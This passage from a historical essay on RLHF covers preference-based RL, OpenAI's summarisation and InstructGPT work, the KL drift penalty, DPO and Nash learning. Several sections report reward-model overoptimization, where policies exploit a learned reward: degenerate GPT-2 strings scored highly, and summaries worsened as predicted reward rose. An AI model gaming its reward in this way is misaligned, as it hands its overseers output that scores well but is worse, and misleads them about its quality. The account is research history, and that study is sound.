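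*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the procedure to GPT-3 and to many kinds of requests from OpenAI's customers. Judges preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Judges who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not merely learned the preferences of the people who trained it.

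### Whom the papers credit

None of the three reference lists contains a paper by Akrour, Fürnkranz or Wirth, or the 2012 paper by Wilson's group. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and its 2018 follow-up on Atari. Ziegler and colleagues mention "a long history" of learning rewards from people through interaction, but cite no such work from before 2017.

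Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to learning to rank, the study of how to order search results, rather than to the work on robots and games, which they treat as a related line of research. They cite a 2002 paper in which Thorsten Joachims trained a search engine with a ranking support vector machine, the kind of method that the French group used for its utilities in 2011. Both literatures therefore draw on earlier ranking work that neither the Europeans nor OpenAI invented.

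Christiano co-wrote all three papers, and his 2017 paper had cited six by the school, so ignorance cannot explain the missing citations. The three papers probably cited their nearest predecessors, with the 2017 paper standing in for everything before it. Someone who came to the subject through language models would then have found the European work only by following the references back another step.

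*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to preference-based RL, which the French group and the Marburg–Darmstadt group introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF came later and at first referred to the same idea. Christiano and colleagues wrote of preference-based RL in their 2017 paper, which people now cite as a founding work of RLHF. The survey uses RLHF as the wider term, which also covers numerical scores, corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language.

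Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the German paper of 2011, and Paul Weng, who worked with Busa-Fekete on racing policies, wrote the survey with two others. Both have a stake in this version of the history, but the dates support it. The survey shows that the school had the idea early, but the reference lists in OpenAI's papers suggest that the language-model teams were not working from the school's papers.

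The teams claimed few new ideas. Ziegler and colleagues say they extended earlier work on learned rewards by adding pretrained models and a penalty for drifting from them, and otherwise applied the method straightforwardly. Stiennon and colleagues list four contributions: better summaries than strong baselines, transfer to news articles, an analysis of the reward model, and a public dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues call their work a "direct application of RLHF" to a broad range of language tasks.

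### Starting from a model that can already write

The agents of 2017 began by moving at random. A pretrained language model has already learned to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, so its first attempts are readable and people can judge them usefully from the start.

Pretraining also helped with what Wirth and colleagues had considered the field's greatest difficulty, the need for either good features or many preferences. Ziegler and colleagues computed the reward as a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers with which GPT-2 internally represents a text. Before it is trained on preferences, this reward model has the same form as the French group's linear utility, ⟨w, φ⟩. But its features φ come from a network pretrained on millions of pages, and training then adjusts the whole network as well as the weights.

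With these features, 5,000 choices were enough for the style tasks, and 10,000 or 20,000 did no better. Christiano and colleagues had collected a similar number of answers, 5,500, for a single Atari game. In their summarisation experiments, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. A laboratory that could train larger models therefore had a second way to improve its reward model, besides collecting more comparisons.

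Researchers in translation and dialogue had already been pretraining policies before RL since about 2015, usually with automatic scores as the reward, and Ibarz and colleagues had started their Atari agents from human demonstrations in 2018. The language-model papers added pretraining on general text, which let one network serve as the starting point for many tasks.

Money also became a barrier at this point. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final RL training of their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI had already paid for the pretraining, so adding human feedback increased its computation by less than 2%. A university group without such a model would have had to pay for the pretraining first. Even the smaller summarisation model of Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days, compared with one for an Atari run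 in 2017. It also needed thousands of hours of human judging.

### The penalty for drifting away

A reward model is only reliable for text that resembles what people have judged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore replaced the reward r(x, y) for answering a prompt x with the text y by

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)],

where ρ is the original language model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model would have written a certain summary with probability one in a million, and the new model writes it with probability one in a thousand. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. With β at 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the summary loses 0.35 points of reward.

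The average of this logarithm over the new model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. When training GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold the divergence near 10. At that level, each of the 24 tokens in a continuation can become, on average, about one and a half times as likely as before. Without the penalty, GPT-2 produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the reward model scored highly but no human reader liked.

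A programming error accidentally showed what the penalty does. It reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. The model therefore kept writing fluent English while it was trained towards the opposite of what people wanted. The judges had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and didn't find out until training had finished.

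Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to earlier work by Natasha Jaques. In *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), a network first learned to write melodies from examples, and RL then taught it some rules of music theory. The method maximised

E[r(τ)]/c − KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the original network, q is the new one, τ is a melody, and c is a constant. Multiplying by c gives the expected reward minus c times the divergence, which is the OpenAI objective with c in place of β. Jaques and colleagues also had the same motive, because they did not trust hand-written rules to capture everything that makes a melody good. They in turn took the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory. So the combination with human comparisons was new in 2019, but not the penalty itself.

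The Darmstadt group's 2016 algorithm came fairly close. It also limited how far the policy could diverge, but measured the divergence from the previous round's policy. This keeps each step small, but many steps in the same direction can still take the policy far from where it began. Jaques and colleagues draw this distinction and name a 2010 paper by Jan Peters and others among the methods that restrict single steps. Anchoring the policy to a fixed starting point only makes sense if that point is already good, and the Darmstadt agents had none. The French group's exploration bonus had even done the opposite, pushing robots towards unfamiliar behaviour.

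The penalty partly replaced the continued questioning used in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues at first kept asking people to judge new texts throughout training. This seemed to help with summaries but not with style, and it complicated the software and made it hard to catch bad judges in time. They recommended collecting answers in large batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. For InstructGPT, most comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through RL. So the 2017 paper's most original finding, that a judge must keep correcting the agent, became less central to the method that made RLHF famous, at least while the model stayed near its starting point.

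### One reward for the whole answer

The algorithms of 2016 and 2017 learned a reward for each step, but the language-model papers went back to scoring the whole output. Stiennon and colleagues gave the model its learned reward only when a summary was complete. Ouyang and colleagues described their set-up as a bandit environment, in which the agent receives a prompt and gives one answer, and the episode ends after a single reward.

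InstructGPT scores an answer as a whole, much as the utility of the French robots of 2011 scored a whole run. The judge of an answer can therefore consider the order of its sentences or a contradiction between its opening and its end, which a sum of separate step rewards cannot easily express. But the learning algorithm again has to work out which of several hundred tokens earned the score, a problem the French group's evolution strategy had avoided. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a descendant of the TRPO algorithm of 2015, together with a second network that predicts the final reward of an unfinished text. When a new token raises that prediction, PPO makes the token more likely.

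Comparisons from a common starting state also returned. People judging InstructGPT compared answers to the same prompt, which avoided the 2017 difficulty with clips that begin in different situations. This is easy with language because a program can submit the same prompt any number of times. Adding a token to a text also has an entirely predictable result, as a chess move does. A language model therefore comes with the restartable simulator that the Marburg–Darmstadt method of 2012 had needed.

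The judges for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so they did not answer in pairs either. The expert in the French experiments of 2011 had also given rankings. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking overlap so much that a reward model overfits when trained on them as separate examples. They solved this by processing each ranking as a unit, which also saved computation.

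### How far to trust a reward model

Ibarz and colleagues had shown on Atari that an agent can exploit a frozen reward model. Stiennon and colleagues measured this effect as optimisation increased. They trained models with weaker and weaker drift penalties and asked people to compare the models' summaries with those written by the Reddit authors. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model predicted further improvement. Under the strongest optimisation, the predicted scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

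Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for a formula. They needed far more judgements than they could buy, so they let a "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its answers. The school's simulated oracle thus reappeared at OpenAI, for much the same reason. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score under RL follows

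R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty). The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and is back at its starting value where log d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the peak lies at d = 2.7, a divergence of about 7. By a divergence of about 55, optimisation has undone all the improvement.

This is probably the most substantial scientific addition of the language-model period, because it gave laboratories a way to estimate a danger that was already known. It is less informative about how many answers a learner needs, which was the question that mattered most to the French group. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not produce an explicit law for it. A formula for the effect of a gold-standard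 model's mistakes also might not hold for human mistakes, which may follow other patterns.

### European work on text

Two European groups had worked on learning from human judgements of text before or alongside OpenAI. One was at Darmstadt, in Iryna Gurevych's laboratory rather than Fürnkranz's. In 2018 Yang Gao (not the Gao of the scaling laws), Meyer and Gurevych presented a summarisation system called APRIL, for "Active Preference ReInforcement Learning", almost the same name as the French algorithm of 2012. The system built summaries from sentences in several documents on the same subject. It first asked a user to compare pairs of summaries and learned a ranking from the answers, then used RL to search for the highest-ranked summary.

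In these experiments, simulated users gave the answers, based on several models of how people respond. Human evaluators afterwards preferred APRIL's summaries to those of SPPI, an earlier interactive method. A longer paper, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), added experiments in which real users taught the system, and reported that they could easily give reliable preferences. According to the paper, existing methods took several thousand rounds of interaction even with perfect simulated users, and the new method was meant to need fewer.

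Later in 2019, Florian Böhm and others at the same laboratory and in Israel published a paper much closer to OpenAI's approach. As Stiennon and colleagues describe it, Böhm's team learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. People preferred summaries from a system trained on this reward to those from one trained on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary.

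The other group was Stefan Riezler's at Heidelberg, which worked mainly on translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected human judgements of 800 machine translations, both as ratings on a five-point scale and as pairwise preferences. A reward learned from the ratings improved the translation system by a little over one point of BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. In another study that year, Kreutzer and others used eBay customers' ratings of translated product titles. Those ratings were too unreliable to help, but signals from customers' searches worked better.

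The Heidelberg results partly contradict the school's founding argument. After the researchers corrected for how generous each judge was, five-point ratings were more reliable than comparisons and easier to learn from. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 but gave up, because good judges used the scale differently from one another and shifted their standards as the model improved. Both findings may be right, since the Heidelberg judges rated a fixed set of translations and so had less reason to shift their standards.

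Stiennon and colleagues name Böhm's paper and Ziegler's as the work most directly related to their own, and all three OpenAI papers cite research from both Darmstadt and Heidelberg. European research therefore contributed to the literature behind InstructGPT, but it was research on language and came from different laboratories than those that founded preference-based RL.

The reasons neither group built something like InstructGPT are again mostly inference. Gao's system could only select existing sentences, and it learned one user's preferences for one set of documents, so what it learned would not have helped with a recipe or a computer program. Gao's group also aimed to ask users fewer questions, as the French group had. The Heidelberg group worked on translation, which had plenty of reference translations to imitate, so there was less to gain from human judgement. Neither group had GPT-3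 or a stream of requests from customers. Ziegler and colleagues drew a similar contrast with Böhm's paper, saying that it examined one data set in more detail while they wanted more tasks and a "larger computational scale".

### Training a policy without a reward model

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that the reward model and the RL could both be left out. The starting point is a result that Ziegler and colleagues had already used to check their own training. For a given reward r and penalty strength β, the best possible policy is

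π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is impossible to compute in practice, because it involves every text the model could write. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. So the term cancels, and

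P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ( β log[π(y₁ | x)/ρ(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/ρ(y₂ | x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A program can now adjust π until this formula predicts people's choices. Before training, π equals ρ and every prediction is 50%. If training makes the chosen answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, then with β = 0.1 the prediction rises to 61%.

Akrour groups DPO with the 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues, as methods that learn a policy from preferences without first learning a reward. The grouping is well founded. In the 2012 method, the label ranker was itself the policy, and it learned which action is better in a given state. DPO learns this too, if the prompt is treated as the state and the answer as the action. Both methods use ordinary supervised learning from examples.

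The reasoning behind the two is very different, though. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to avoid numerical scores and left some pairs of outcomes unranked, whereas DPO assumes that a single score explains all the preferences and stores it inside the policy, as β log(π/ρ). The 2012 method simulated what followed each action to get preferences between actions, while people who compare two finished answers see the whole result at once. The method also trained a separate small model for every pair of actions. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens as the actions, it would have needed about 1.26 billion models.

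The method that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published in 2012 may be closer to DPO. Like DPO, it wrote the probability of the judge's answer directly as a function of the policy, with no reward in between. But somebody had to define how to measure the distance between runs, which DPO doesn't need because a language model assigns a probability to any text.

Kaufmann and colleagues write that learning policies directly from preferences was "almost not practiced for a long time" and was revived mainly for language models. The revival seems to owe little to the older papers, since the derivation of DPO starts from the drift penalty, which none of them had. Dropping the reward model also doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula with α and β also fits DPO and similar methods when another language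 model judges the answers. Their answers also improve and then get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point.

### Preferences that do not fit one score

DPO and InstructGPT both assume that each answer has a score and that people tend to prefer the answer with the higher one. Pooled preferences may not fit this assumption when judges disagree, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their judges agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Suppose three judges rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are equal for all three answers, so they predict a 50% split for every pair.

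In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues (2023) train a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, without scoring either. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither of two players can gain by changing strategy. For the three judges, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

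The preference model is the same kind of object as the preference relations that a few of the school's algorithms learned. The method's aim also resembles that of Busa-Fekete's group, who raced policies against each other so that circular preferences would do no harm. Munos and colleagues place their method within preference-based RL and cite the school's work, including both 2011 papers. They clearly knew the older literature when they returned to its ideas, which is not evident in the papers that led to InstructGPT.

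The two approaches can still select different policies. Busa-Fekete's group looked for the policy with the highest sum of winning probabilities. Suppose policy A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B always beats C. A's sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and B's is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so B ranks first because it always beats the weak policy C. A Bradley–Terry score fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would also put B first. Nash learning selects A because A beats each of the others more than half the time.

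*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), by Swamy and colleagues, simplified the search for such policies. One policy produces several attempts, which are compared with each other, and the reward for each attempt is the share of comparisons it wins. Busa-Fekete's group had used the share of wins to eliminate whole policies, while Swamy and colleagues used it to train a single large network.

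The judge's option to leave a pair unranked, which was part of the German programme, has not returned in any of these methods. They all give each answer in a pair a probability of winning, and the two probabilities add up to one. A preference model can only record an unranked pair as a 50% chance for each answer, so it doesn't distinguish a judge who cannot choose between the answers from one who finds them equally good.
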